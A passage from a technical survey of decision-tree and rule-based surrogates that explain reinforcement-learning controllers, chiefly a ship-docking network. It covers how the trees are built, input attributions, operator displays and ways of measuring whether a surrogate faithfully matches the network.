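A tree whose leaves each output a constant approximates a smooth command in steps. Suppose the correct force is −100 newtons for each metre of error, as in the proportional part of the ferry's controller, and the error lies between −1 and 1 metre. To stay within 5 newtons of the correct force, each leaf can cover at most 0.1 metres, so the tree needs 20 leaves. If a second input matters just as much, it needs 1,600 leaves. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged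 running robot with six motors. The tree earned 96 percent of the network's return but was too large for anyone to read as a whole.

A linear leaf holds a formula such as −100*x* − 100*y*, and one such leaf reproduces this example exactly. A tree with linear leaves is called a linear model tree, the kind that Gjærum and colleagues fitted to the docking network. Each leaf is harder to read because it has a coefficient for every input and every command.

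The tests can also change. An ordinary test compares one input with a threshold, so a slanting boundary between "push left" and "push right" becomes another staircase. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold and can follow the slant directly. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, found a tree with just one such test for Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car pushes right if

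0.3072*x* − 34.55*v* ≤ −0.1461

and left otherwise, where *x* is position and *v* is velocity. Near the bottom of the valley, at *x* = −0.5, the test is true for almost any movement to the right, so the rule amounts to pushing the way the car is already going. The tree has five parameters, compared with 134,656 for the networks used in training.

Most oblique tests are harder to interpret. For cart-pole, Engelhardt and colleagues obtained a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, which has no direct physical meaning. They varied each weight to see which ones affected the return, and found that the cart's speed was irrelevant and its weight could be set to zero. In many other trees the largest weight did not belong to the most important input, so a reader can't judge importance from the size of the weights alone.

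### Which states should the training data contain?

Engelhardt and colleagues also compared three sources of training data on seven small control tasks. Each method used 30,000 states, and the network supplied the command for every one:

- **Network's runs:** all the states came from runs in which the network steered.
- **Random states:** the program drew states at random from a box slightly larger than the region the network had visited.
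- **Tree's runs:** 20,000 states came from the network's runs, and 10 further rounds each added 1,000 that the best tree so far had reached. This is close to DAgger.

The table gives the smallest depth at which a tree with oblique tests solved each task. Depth is the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf. The researchers tried depths up to 10.

| Task | Network's runs | Random states | Tree's runs |
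|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 1 | Not solved | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole down | Not solved | Not solved | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | Not solved | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mountain Car with continuous commands | 1 | 1, but unreliable | 1 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Records of the network's runs contain too many examples of some states and none of others. A good pendulum controller swings the pendulum up quickly and then holds it there, so most records show a pendulum that is already upright. Random states fill the gaps, but they also include states that the network never had to handle, where its commands may be arbitrary, and some that are physically impossible.

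Data from the tree's runs worked best, but only with oblique tests. With tests on single inputs, trees could handle just one more task using those data than using data from the network's runs. Some of the third method's advantage may come from having more attempts, because it chose the best of 110 oblique trees at each depth, 10 from each of 11 fits, while the other methods chose the best of 10. It also took about 34 minutes for cart-pole, compared with 3 minutes for each of the others.

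In six of the seven tasks, some trees from the third method matched or beat the network they imitated. A tree that beats the network must act differently in some states. That is useful if the tree will replace the network, but it makes the tree a less accurate description of what the network does.

Li and colleagues also object to DAgger's extra data, because states that the network would never meet can still change the tree's structure and make it less consistent with the network. If the tree only explains the network while the network steers, a developer might therefore do better to train the tree on states the network itself reaches, including those it reaches after wind or a sensor fault disturbs it. A tree that steers by itself also needs training on the states that its own mistakes lead to.

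### ORCAID

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, combine most of these ideas for controllers with continuous commands. ORCAID builds its surrogate in four stages:

1. It runs the network, groups similar states into clusters and draws new states from around the cluster centres. This stops the most common states from dominating the data. The network supplies the commands for the new states.
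2. It grows a tree with oblique tests and linear leaves, and drops inputs that contribute little to a leaf's formula.
3. It merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both nearly as well, and writes the result as if-then rules.
4. It lets the rules steer, adds states where their commands differ greatly from the network's, and refits. It stops when the return falls or no such states remain.

For Mountain Car, one example surrogate has only two rules and performs as well as the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, averaging nine runs for each. They compared it to ordinary trees with constant leaves and to Cubist, an older method that combines linear formulas with single-input tests. All three methods used a DAgger loop. Each cell below gives the return as a percentage of the network's, followed by the surrogate's size.

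| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98%, 24 | 99%, 185 | 97%, 49 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 59 | 93%, 1,625 | 95%, 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90%, 316 | 39%, 4,099 | 88%, 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84%, 19 | 85%, 848 | 82%, 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103%, 146 | 5%, 4,147 | 69%, 1,595 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 80%, 457 | 56%, 3,328 | 81%, 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 62 | 95%, 2,384 | 101%, 2,761 |
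| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 89%, 720 | 17%, 4,238 | 86%, 850 |
| Half Cheetah | 78%, 3,215 | 47%, 6,032 | 85%, 7,500 |

ORCAID's surrogates are the smallest in every row. The paper's claim that they perform at least as well as the alternatives is too strong, since Cubist did clearly better on Swimmer. Cubist's lead on Half Cheetah is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

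The size comparison is also unfair to ordinary trees. For ORCAID, size is the number of non-zero coefficients plus the number of conditions that define the regions. For an ordinary tree, each leaf counts once for every input, even though it holds only constants, and once for every test above it. A tree with one test and two leaves therefore has a size of 10 on Inverted Pendulum, which has four inputs. By the same formula, the Half Cheetah trees had at most about 240 leaves, compared with 4,879 in the tree by Bastani and colleagues. That may help explain why these trees achieved only 47 percent of the network's return and the earlier one achieved 96 percent, although the two studies also trained different networks.

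A surrogate model that closely matches the network's commands may still control the robot poorly. In the Inverted Double Pendulum task, for example, a small error at the wrong moment can topple the pendulum. ORCAID and Cubist had the same average squared error on test data for this task, but ORCAID earned 103 percent of the network's return and Cubist earned 69 percent.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to find weaknesses in the networks. Swimmer, for instance, is symmetrical, so a rule that works when it bends one way should, when mirrored, work when it bends the other way. When they mirrored some of the rules and let them override the network in the mirrored situations, return rose by up to 4.2 percent. This suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry, a gap that a developer could correct with more training.

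It is still unknown whether people would understand the rules. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to score the surrogates for interpretability and left a study with people for future work. Two rules for Mountain Car are easy to take in, but the 3,215 coefficients and conditions for Half Cheetah are not.

### Programs and formulas

A surrogate can also be a short program. In 2018, Verma and colleagues used a trained network to guide a search through programs built from a fixed set of operations and inputs. The resulting programs resembled PID controllers like the ferry's, so an engineer could read their gains. But according to Bastani and colleagues, neural networks outperformed the programs even on cart-pole. Engelhardt and colleagues could not reproduce the results Verma's team had published, and their own shallow trees did better than those results.

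Symbolic formulas are another option. In 2018, Hein, Udluft and Runkler used genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and combines candidate expressions and keeps the best ones, to produce readable policies for continuous states and commands. These policies have no loops, so they are essentially formulas. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe that work as limited to simpler problems. A short formula is easy to inspect, but a controller that behaves differently in open water and beside a quay may need something like a tree's tests to separate the two cases.

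## How does a surrogate explain a ship's docking controller as it runs?

While the docking network steers the ship, the linear model tree that Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas fitted to it receives the same nine inputs at every step. The tree computes its own estimate of each command using a formula that shows how much each input contributed.

Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can also attribute a command to its inputs. LIME fits a small linear model around the current state for each explanation, and SHAP divides the credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas object that SHAP takes a lot of computation, and that both methods feed the network altered inputs that may never occur together. An altered state might put the berthing point two metres away and the nearest obstacle 100 metres away, even though the berth is at the quay, which is itself an obstacle.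 A tree takes time to build, but it can then explain each command in real time.

### Growing the tree

Each test in the tree compares one input with a threshold. To find a good test, the program spreads candidate thresholds evenly across the range of each input:

threshold = min + (*n* + *r*) × (max − min) / *N*

Here *N* is the size of the grid, *n* is the threshold's place in it, and *r* is a random number between −0.02 and 0.02. If the distances ran from 0 to 400 metres and *N* were 40, there would be a threshold every 10 metres, shifted by up to 20 centimetres. For each candidate input and threshold, the program fits linear formulas to the records on either side of the threshold and adds up their errors over all five commands. It keeps the pair with the lowest total.

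The program then splits the leaf where a new test would improve the fit most, after another random adjustment of up to 2 percent. It stops when it reaches a set number of leaves, or when no further test would reduce the error and leave enough records on both sides. Because the tree's depth has no limit, it can use many tests where the manoeuvres are complex and few where they are simple. In the finished tree, the shallowest leaves come after 5 tests and the deepest after 15.

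The random adjustments produce a different tree each time, so a developer can build several and keep the best. They only partly offset the program's short-sightedness, because it can still reject a test that looks poor but would have allowed an excellent one further down the tree. The grid is also sensitive to outliers. In the example above, a single record at 4,000 metres would put the thresholds 100 metres apart.

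### Getting the right records

Getting a balanced set of records was both the most important and the most difficult part. The number of records an area needs depends on how nonlinear the network's behaviour is there. A few dozen might be enough where the network just heads for the harbour, but an area where it reverses one thruster and swivels another would need many more. The developer doesn't know in advance which areas need more records.

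Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas therefore collected data in rounds. They drew the first states at random and built a tree from the network's commands in those states. Then they let the tree control the ship in the simulator, took more samples from the runs that ended in failure, and built another tree from the enlarged data set. After ten rounds they compared the trees on separate data and chose the one from the ninth. The procedure resembles DAgger, but it takes new states mainly from failed runs, where the tree's mistakes are most likely to matter. It was slow because the data set grew each round, so each tree took longer to build than the last.

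### From a formula to an attribution

Each leaf holds one linear formula per command. The attribution for input *f* is

*I_f* = *a_f x_f* / Σ|*a_j x_j*|

where *x_f* is the input's current value and *a_f* is its coefficient in the formula. The denominator adds up the sizes of all the products, ignoring their signs, so the sizes of the attributions always add up to 100 percent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the formula for one thruster's force has three terms and a constant of 15 kilonewtons:

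| Input | Value | Coefficient | Product | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the berth, ahead | 20 m | 2 | 40 | 40/80 = 50% |
| Forward speed | 1 m/s | −30 | −30 | −30/80 = −37.5% |
| Heading difference | 20° | 0.5 | 10 | 10/80 = 12.5% |

The force is 40 − 30 + 10 + 15 = 35 kilonewtons. An engineer could read the attributions to mean that the controller applies forward force because the berth is still some way off, but less of it because the ship is already moving.

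### What the attributions leave out

The attribution formula leaves out the constant, so changing it from 15 to 50 would make the thruster push twice as hard without changing the three percentages. A leaf that holds only a constant therefore gives no attributions.

The explanation also omits the tests that led to the leaf. Suppose the tree has one leaf for obstacles more than 15 metres away and another for closer ones, where the formula for the thruster command is −40 times the forward speed. When the vessel comes within 15 metres of an obstacle, the thruster goes into reverse. The attribution for that command is 100 percent forward speed and zero for the obstacle, even though the obstacle caused the change. In their follow-up, Gjærum and colleagues accept that the tests matter but warn against simply adding them to the explanation, because even a tree with no redundant branches can contain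 tests that are irrelevant to a particular result.

Multiplying each coefficient by the input's value also causes a problem at the berth. The distances to the berthing point are close to zero there, so their attributions are too (assuming the formulas take distances in metres). Yet a controller holding a vessel in place must respond to those distances as soon as the vessel drifts.

This may have affected the one run that Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas describe in detail. For roughly the first 250 steps, the attributions were largest for the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, as one would expect during an approach. From about step 250 to step 750, the attributions changed quickly and no input stood out. Once the vessel had arrived, the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle dominated the attributions for all five commands. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas defend this last result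 by arguing that those two inputs and the rate of turn were changing most, while the distances to the berth hardly changed, so the changing inputs must have caused the changes in the commands. That is true of the changes, but the formula divides up the command itself, so an input that stays constant can still have a large product.

The tree also explains the five commands one at a time, although they act together on the vessel. Each azimuth thruster has a force and an angle. If the force is zero, the angle has no effect, but the tree would still produce a full set of attributions for the angle. Different combinations of commands can also have the same effect. Two stern thrusters pushing straight ahead at 50 kilonewtons each give the vessel the same forward force as two at 71 kilonewtons turned 45 degrees in opposite directions, because the sideways forces cancel. A seafarer would want to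 know why the vessel is moving ahead, and separate explanations of two forces and two angles don't directly answer that.

### How closely the tree followed the network

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas compared the two sets of commands over 1,000 runs from random starting points. They stopped each run at step 800 because by then most vessels had docked and were repeating the same few states, where the tree copies the controller well. Including those states would have made the tree look more accurate than it was during the approach.

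The tree's mean error was between 7.6 and 9.3 percent of each command's range. This was about 15 kilonewtons in force and 15 degrees in angle for the azimuth thrusters, and 9 kilonewtons for the tunnel thruster. The standard deviations were between 11 and 16 percent, so some errors were much larger than the average. The largest errors usually came at the start of a run, far from the harbour, where the tree's commands followed the network's but with a lot of noise.

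Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas also let the tree steer and counted any contact with an obstacle as a failure, even a bump that a real harbour would tolerate. The tree failed "approximately 3% more often" than the network. They don't give the network's failure rate, so this could mean three more failures in every 100 runs or only 3 percent more failures than the network had. In the runs where only the tree failed, the tree and the network typically steered similar paths, and they argue that the explanations were still useful there. The paths differed most in runs where the network failed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the tree to find out why it failed.

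The tree is also large. It has 681 leaves, each with five formulas of ten coefficients (nine for the inputs and one constant). That makes 34,050 coefficients, about a fifth of the network's 166,405 parameters, plus 680 tests. The tree is too large to be simulatable, but it is decomposable, since each coefficient has a physical meaning, in units such as kilonewtons per metre, within one group of states. Computing the five commands takes at most 15 comparisons and 45 multiplications, so a person doing one operation per second would need about a minute, compared with 46 hours for the network.

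### Ordering the inputs

Later in 2021, Gjærum and colleagues made the trees smaller and more accurate by restricting the search. The program now looks for tests in a fixed order, intended to match the logic of a ship's guidance system:

1. position and heading relative to the berth
2. distance and direction to the nearest obstacle
3. speeds and rate of turn

They left out the contact flag, which matters only in training. Tests on related inputs are now close together in the tree, so a reader can more easily find the part that applies to a given situation. The restriction also cut the time to build a tree with 50 leaves from 171 seconds to 118.

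A program with fewer choices finds a better tree, apparently because an engineer's knowledge of docking ruled out some of the bad ones. The unrestricted program picked the test that looked best at each step rather than searching for the best tree overall.

The records came from the network's own runs, with 800 starting points for training, 50 for validation and 150 for testing. Gjærum and colleagues found that they no longer needed to sample from failed runs. The table gives each tree's mean error as a share of the command's range:

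| Command | First tree, 681 leaves | Unordered, 467 leaves | Ordered, 312 leaves | Ordered, 100 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth thruster 1, force | 9.3% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Azimuth thruster 2, force | 8.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Azimuth thruster 1, angle | 9.2% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Azimuth thruster 2, angle | 7.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Tunnel thruster, force | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

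The last three trees are the fairest to compare, because the first one had different test runs. The tree with 100 leaves clearly beat the unordered tree with 467. The 100-leaf tree has 4,500 coefficients and the 312-leaf tree has 14,040, so both are too large to take in as a whole. Gjærum and colleagues conclude that only accuracy should decide between them, which favours the larger one. That seems a little hasty, since a developer who wants to check every leaf would have about a third as many to read in the smaller tree.

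Despite better averages, the trees did not control the vessel reliably. From one starting point, where the route passed close to the harbour's edge, the network docked but all three trees hit the boundary. Another starting point required the vessel to back out and then straighten up. Gjærum and colleagues write that both ordered trees docked from there, but their plot captions label both runs as failures. They give no overall failure rate for the new trees.

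They also compared the total force and turning moment on the vessel, which avoids counting two equivalent combinations of thruster commands as a disagreement. In the two runs they plotted, the tree's totals followed the network's closely, except for sudden jumps when the vessel's state moved from one leaf of the tree to another.

*Machine learning in robotics*, Gjærum's doctoral thesis, collects this work and a 2023 comparison of methods for building such trees. In that comparison, putting the inputs in a hierarchy again made trees more accurate and faster to build. The comparison also showed that a tree should predict all the commands together to capture how they depend on each other. The docking trees already do this when choosing their tests, but their attributions treat each command separately.

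None of the docking trees uses oblique tests, which Gjærum and colleagues rejected as harder to read and much slower to build. ORCAID, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, reduces the build time. It first compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions, then picks a few records at random and uses the plane through them as a candidate test. It tries many such planes in parallel and keeps the one that fits best. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues didn't try the method on docking.

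*Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a thesis on another ship-steering task, found that a linear model tree's attributions looked comparable to SHAP's. It suggests that such a tree might replace the network if an expert were satisfied with the tree's behavior and readability.

### A display for the developer and one for the seafarer

Gjærum and colleagues designed different displays for developers and seafarers. A developer studies the controller in a simulator, with no time pressure, to find the odd cases where it misbehaves. A seafarer has to decide within seconds whether to take over, often under stress and while watching other instruments.

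The developer's display plots all the attributions, states and commands at every step of a run. Shading marks the gap between the network's command and the tree's, so the developer can see where the explanation is doubtful. The plots take a long time to study.

The seafarer's display shows the thruster forces and angles on a picture of the vessel, along with the total force and moment. It groups the attributions into four bars, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading. To calculate each bar, the program adds up the sizes of the attributions for that group's inputs across all five commands. A long velocity bar means that velocity strongly influenced the commands, and Gjærum and colleagues warn against reading it as high speed.

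The simplification has drawbacks that they don't discuss. Adding up absolute values removes the signs, so the bar is the same whether velocity made a thruster push harder or ease off. The angle of an idle thruster also counts as much as the force of one at full power. Their design puts the shading that warns of a gap between the tree and the network on the developer's display, although the seafarer may have to act on a wrong explanation.

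No seafarer or developer tested the displays in the study. Gjærum and colleagues say both groups should evaluate them, including the displays' effect on trust.

### Answering "what if?"

People often ask why a machine did one thing rather than another. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, used the tree with 312 leaves to answer in the form "if the state had differed in this way, the commands would have differed in that way". The program works in three steps:

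1. It ranks the other leaves by how close they are to the current one in the tree.
2. Within a nearby leaf, it searches for a state that differs little from the present one, preferably in only a few inputs, but leads to very different commands.
3. It gives that state to the network and reports what the network would do.

The last step improves on the attributions because its answer comes from the network. The tree only guides the search, so the answer is correct even where the tree is a poor copy. The program may still miss a closer or more informative state. It took 0.036 seconds on average over 250 docking states, fast enough to use during a manoeuvre.

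Some of the suggested states are physically impossible. The same study covers a pendulum whose inputs include the horizontal and vertical position of its tip. The tip can only move in a circle, so changing one coordinate alone nearly always describes a pendulum of the wrong length. Replacing the two coordinates with an angle solved this. Gjærum and colleagues expect the problem to be much harder for docking, where a vessel can't, for instance, get closer to the quay without also changing its position relative to the berth. They leave for future work whether these explanations help people understand the system.

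### Officers and real vessels

Seafarers have tried a similar kind of explanation for a different kind of controller. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) explains a conventional collision-avoidance planner that scores possible routes on seven costs, such as collision risk and departure from the planned course. A display compares the proposed route with the original and an alternative, and names the cost on which the proposed route improves most. This needs no surrogate because the planner chooses its route by adding up those same costs.

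Four experienced deck officers watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each of the planner's proposals. They generally rated the explanations as useful for understanding the planner, but their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter because the plotted route was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could speed up decisions in encounters with several ships. In one encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four officers declined the proposal because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break the collision regulations.

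The study had only four participants and no trials without explanations, so it can't show that explanations improved the officers' decisions. It does give a reason to let seafarers call up the docking display when they need it instead of showing it all the time. A test of the docking display would also be harder to pass, because its four bars come from an imitation of the controller.

The docking surrogate seems to have run only in simulation, although learned controllers have been used on real surface vessels. Batista, Ro and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Methodology for Reducing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran one on a vessel that collects floating waste. They measured how the vessel responds and varied the simulator's physics during training, so that the controller would cope with differences between the simulator and real water. They report 13.1 percent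 lower energy use and 7.4 percent shorter task times. A surrogate for such a vessel would also need data recorded on the water, including the effects of wind and current, which the docking simulator leaves out.

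## How can one tell whether a surrogate describes the controller correctly?

The ordered docking trees differed from the network by less than 3 percent of each command's range on average, yet both hit the harbour boundary on a route where the network docked. A small average error can hide a failure like this, so a developer needs more than one measure of fidelity.

### Four measures

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
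|---|---|---|
| Agreement on recorded states | Take states from the network's runs and count how often the surrogate gives the same command | States that only the surrogate would reach, and which disagreements matter |
| Agreement on the surrogate's states | Let the surrogate steer and count how often the network would have given the same command | Which disagreements matter, and whether the network knew what to do there |
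| Return | Let each model steer and compare the total reward | Different behaviour that earns the same reward |
| Similarity of trajectories | Start both models from the same state and compare their paths step by step | Whether a gap is harmless, and why each model chose its commands |

When commands lie on a continuous scale, the surrogate's command rarely matches the controller's exactly. A developer therefore has to either report the average error or set a tolerance, such as 5 percent of the range, and count the states in which the surrogate's error stays within it.

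A high rate of agreement can hide a failure. At 99 percent agreement, a docking of 800 steps has about eight disagreements. The vessel can probably recover from each of them in open water. But if it spends its last 40 steps beside an obstacle and all eight disagreements occur there, agreement beside the obstacle is only 80 percent. Averaging over many runs can hide more. In 100 dockings, 99 percent agreement allows 800 disagreements, so the surrogate could match the network at every step of 99 runs and give the wrong command at every step of the other one. A developer can guard against this by separately reporting the worst run and the agreement near obstacles. The developer can also weight each disagreement by the return it would lose, as VIPER does when it trains a tree.

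An agreement rate also needs a baseline for comparison. If the network commands "ahead" in 95 percent of states, a tree with a single leaf that always commands "ahead" agrees with it 95 percent of the time.

When the surrogate controls the robot, a run that ends in a collision at step 100 contributes 100 states, while a successful run contributes 800. Failed runs therefore count for less in the overall average unless the developer first averages within each run.

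Average return can hide differences between runs. Suppose the network fails from 5 of 100 starting points and the tree fails from 5 others. Their average returns could be equal, although the tree would be wrong about every one of the network's failures. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing returns from the same starting states:

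error = √( average of (network's return − surrogate's return)² ) / surrogate's largest return, ignoring its sign

Squaring the differences stops gains from one starting state from cancelling losses from another. In a test on Mountain Car with 400 starting states, this measure hardly changed with the depth of the tree, and plain agreement was a better guide to performance. The measure also compares only scores, so two vessels that passed an obstacle on opposite sides could count as a perfect match.

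Comparing the paths themselves would catch that difference. The simplest version is the average distance between the two vessels at each step:

*D* = (1/*T*) Σ |*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ′|

Here *x*ₜ is the vessel's position at step *t* when the network steers, and *x*ₜ′ is its position when the surrogate steers. If the surrogate follows the network's path exactly but five seconds late, at one metre per second, it is five metres off throughout, which may be harmless. Beside the quay, an error of 20 centimetres could turn a docking into a collision. The developer should therefore also compare how close the vessel came to an obstacle in each run.

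### When agreement and return conflict

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a case where the surrogate that agreed more often with the network performed much worse. The case comes from LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. The network receives eight inputs, including position, speed and angle, and chooses one of four commands: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine.

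They trained networks with three algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) and fitted three surrogates to each network's recorded commands. One was a decision tree. Another was a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the inputs for each command and picks the command with the highest score. The third was a linear regression, which predicts the command's number and rounds it. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's:

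| Network trained with | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The tree agreed with the DQN network on 78.0 percent of states and the logistic regression on 73.0 percent, yet the logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward. Agreement counts every state equally and is measured only on states that the network visited. The tree may have made its mistakes in the states where they reduced reward most, or it may have drifted into states outside its training data. Qian and colleagues don't report where the disagreements occurred, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

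The linear regression failed for a simpler reason. It averages the command numbers, which are 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. If the controller fires the left engine in some states and the right engine in similar ones, the average can be 2, and the surrogate then fires the main engine.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for a surrogate that will replace the network, but not for one that is supposed to explain it. The logistic regression could reach a return of 198.4 percent only by acting differently from the network. The same is true of the trees that beat their networks in the study by Engelhardt and colleagues.

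A surrogate that performs better than the network is also likely to mislead a reviewer about the network's faults. The DQN network was one of the weaker ones in the study. Someone who read the logistic regression to find out why the network landed badly would be studying the rules of a controller that lands better. A surrogate that performs worse than the network can mislead by suggesting faults that the network doesn't have.

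In the study, 50 people also used a tree fitted to a network for the video game Ms. Pac-Man to work out which command the tree would give. This tests whether people can read the tree, but not whether the tree describes the network correctly.

### The same success rate with different commands

A surrogate can also match the network's return but operate the machine very differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a Master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network to balance a pole on a cart by applying a force between −3 and 3. They then fitted a decision tree of depth 7, which has at most 128 leaves, each with one fixed force.

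They gave the tree an extra input, which they call pole urgency:

urgency = angle + *K* × rate of turn

*K* is a constant. A large angle matters less if the pole is already swinging back, and a test on this sum takes both the angle and the motion into account, as an oblique test would. They also added random noise to the network's commands while recording, so that the data would show how the network recovers from near-failures.

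The tree and the network both balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. Since the reward was one point per step, their returns were also equal. But the network made small, smooth corrections, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force. A tree with fixed forces tends to do this because its smallest available push may be too strong, so the pole overshoots and needs a push the other way. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could severely wear real hardware. Comparing the two command sequences reveals the problem, but comparing success rates or returns does not.

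Their stability claim does not follow from this evidence. They write that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, and that this "mathematically proves" bounded-input bounded-output stability, which means that any disturbance of limited size produces a response of limited size. But their own failure limit is 0.209 radians (12 degrees), so a pole that swung to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) would have failed the test.

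The 0.5 may be a misprint, perhaps for 0.05. Even then, the runs would show only that the pole stayed within the limit in 50 simulations. By the formula for failure-free testing, 50 successes show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 6 percent. A proof would need equations for the cart and pole, and an argument that covers every disturbance up to a stated size. Al-Tamari and Kadour write more carefully in their abstract that simulation results "indicate" stability.

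### Failure outside the training data

A test can overstate fidelity if its states are too similar to those used for training. Dahlin and colleagues fitted surrogates to networks that drive a simulated racing car, and some matched the network on every validation frame. But the validation frames were picked at random from the same laps as the training frames, so most had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. Gjærum and colleagues used different starting points for training and testing their docking trees, which is a harder test, though testing in different weather would be harder still.

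When a state is unlike any in its training records, a tree still outputs a command, with no warning that the records don't support it. A leaf with a fixed command returns that command, while a leaf with a linear formula extends the line, sometimes to absurd values. Suppose a formula fitted at speeds below 1 metre per second includes −30 kilonewtons for each metre per second. At 5 metres per second, that term alone is −150 kilonewtons, although the docking vessel's azimuth thrusters can't go below −70 kilonewtons. The developer could store the range of training records for each leaf and flag any state outside it.

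The network may be unreliable in such states too. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, trained two networks for Mountain Car that performed about equally well. One could tolerate more noise in its estimates of *Q*, the return each command would bring, so they called it more robust. They then fitted trees to each network's estimates and used the trees to control the car.

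| | Less robust network | More robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's score | −147 | −141 |
| Trees' scores | −200 | −153 to −156 |
| Trees' typical error in *Q* | 131 to 158 | 462 to 497 |

A driver that chooses commands at random scores −200, because it uses up all 200 steps without reaching the goal. The trees with the smaller errors were therefore useless as drivers, while those with the larger errors drove nearly as well as their network.

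The errors aren't fully comparable because the two networks may put *Q* on different scales. A tree chooses the command with the highest estimate, so only the order of the estimates matters. Adding 300 to every estimate doesn't change the command, but an error of 1 can change it if the top two are nearly equal. Measuring a surrogate's accuracy on *Q* is therefore a poor substitute for checking its commands.

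Green and Sheppard suggest that the failed trees drove the car into states where the less robust network had never learned a reliable policy. They did not check which states the trees reached. If they are right, more data from those states would only teach the tree to copy arbitrary commands, and the developer should first train the network on those states. A tree that steers badly despite closely matching the network may then indicate a problem with the network as well as the tree.

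### Different trees from the same network

A developer who fits a tree twice to the same network may get two different explanations. Suppose the docking vessel always slows down as it approaches the quay. The tests "less than 50 metres away" and "slower than 1 metre per second" then divide the records in almost the same way. A few extra records can decide which test the program puts at the top, and every test below depends on that choice. Both trees could agree with the network equally often, even though one seems to show that the network relies on distance and the other on speed.

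Bastani, Kim and Bastani measured this effect in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017). They built ten trees from one model, a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, and counted how many corresponding nodes had the same test. On average, 52 percent matched between two trees when each test was chosen using 2,000 new samples, and 67 percent matched with 20,000. For an older method, which could not generate as many samples deep in the tree, the figures were 22 and 25 percent.

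More data helps, and a network can label as many states as the developer wants. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, use this to decide how much data each test needs:

1. They generate new states for one part of the tree and ask the original model to label them.
2. They find the test that divides those states best.
3. For each rival test, they estimate the probability that a fresh sample would favour the rival.
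4. They add up these probabilities, and generate more states until the total is below a chosen limit.

If two tests are almost equally good, this can take an enormous number of states, so they set a maximum and accept some instability. They warn that many published trees may depend more on the sample used to build them than on the original model. They add that instability matters less if the tree replaces the model, because the tree then makes the system's decisions.

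A program could pick the same misleading test every time, so stability doesn't prove that a tree is right. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, therefore assess stability separately from fidelity and interpretability. The program that builds the docking trees shifts its thresholds at random, so a practical check would be to build ten trees and compare their attributions in the same states. If the most important input differed between trees, the developer shouldn't present any one tree's attribution as the network's reason.

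### Size and fidelity

A larger tree can usually follow the network more closely, but is harder to read. In Dahlin and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment, agreement rose steadily as the depth of ordinary trees increased from 2 to 9. To match the network's driving in the racing game, they needed trees with a depth of at least 16 for one track and 20 for three.

Extra leaves can also make a tree worse if they fit chance patterns in the sample. Green and Sheppard pruned leaves that didn't improve predictions on new data. In one cart-pole experiment, this cut the average tree from 121 leaves to 64 and reduced the typical error in *Q* from 3.3 to 1.2. Pruning should therefore be the first step when a tree is too large to read. After that, a developer usually has to give up fidelity to make the tree smaller.

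The developer should measure the same tree that people read. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to a depth of three, with at most eight leaves, but they state that the 78.0 percent agreement and 45.6 percent return come from the full tree. Neither figure measures how well the printed rules describe the network.

### The right command for the wrong reason

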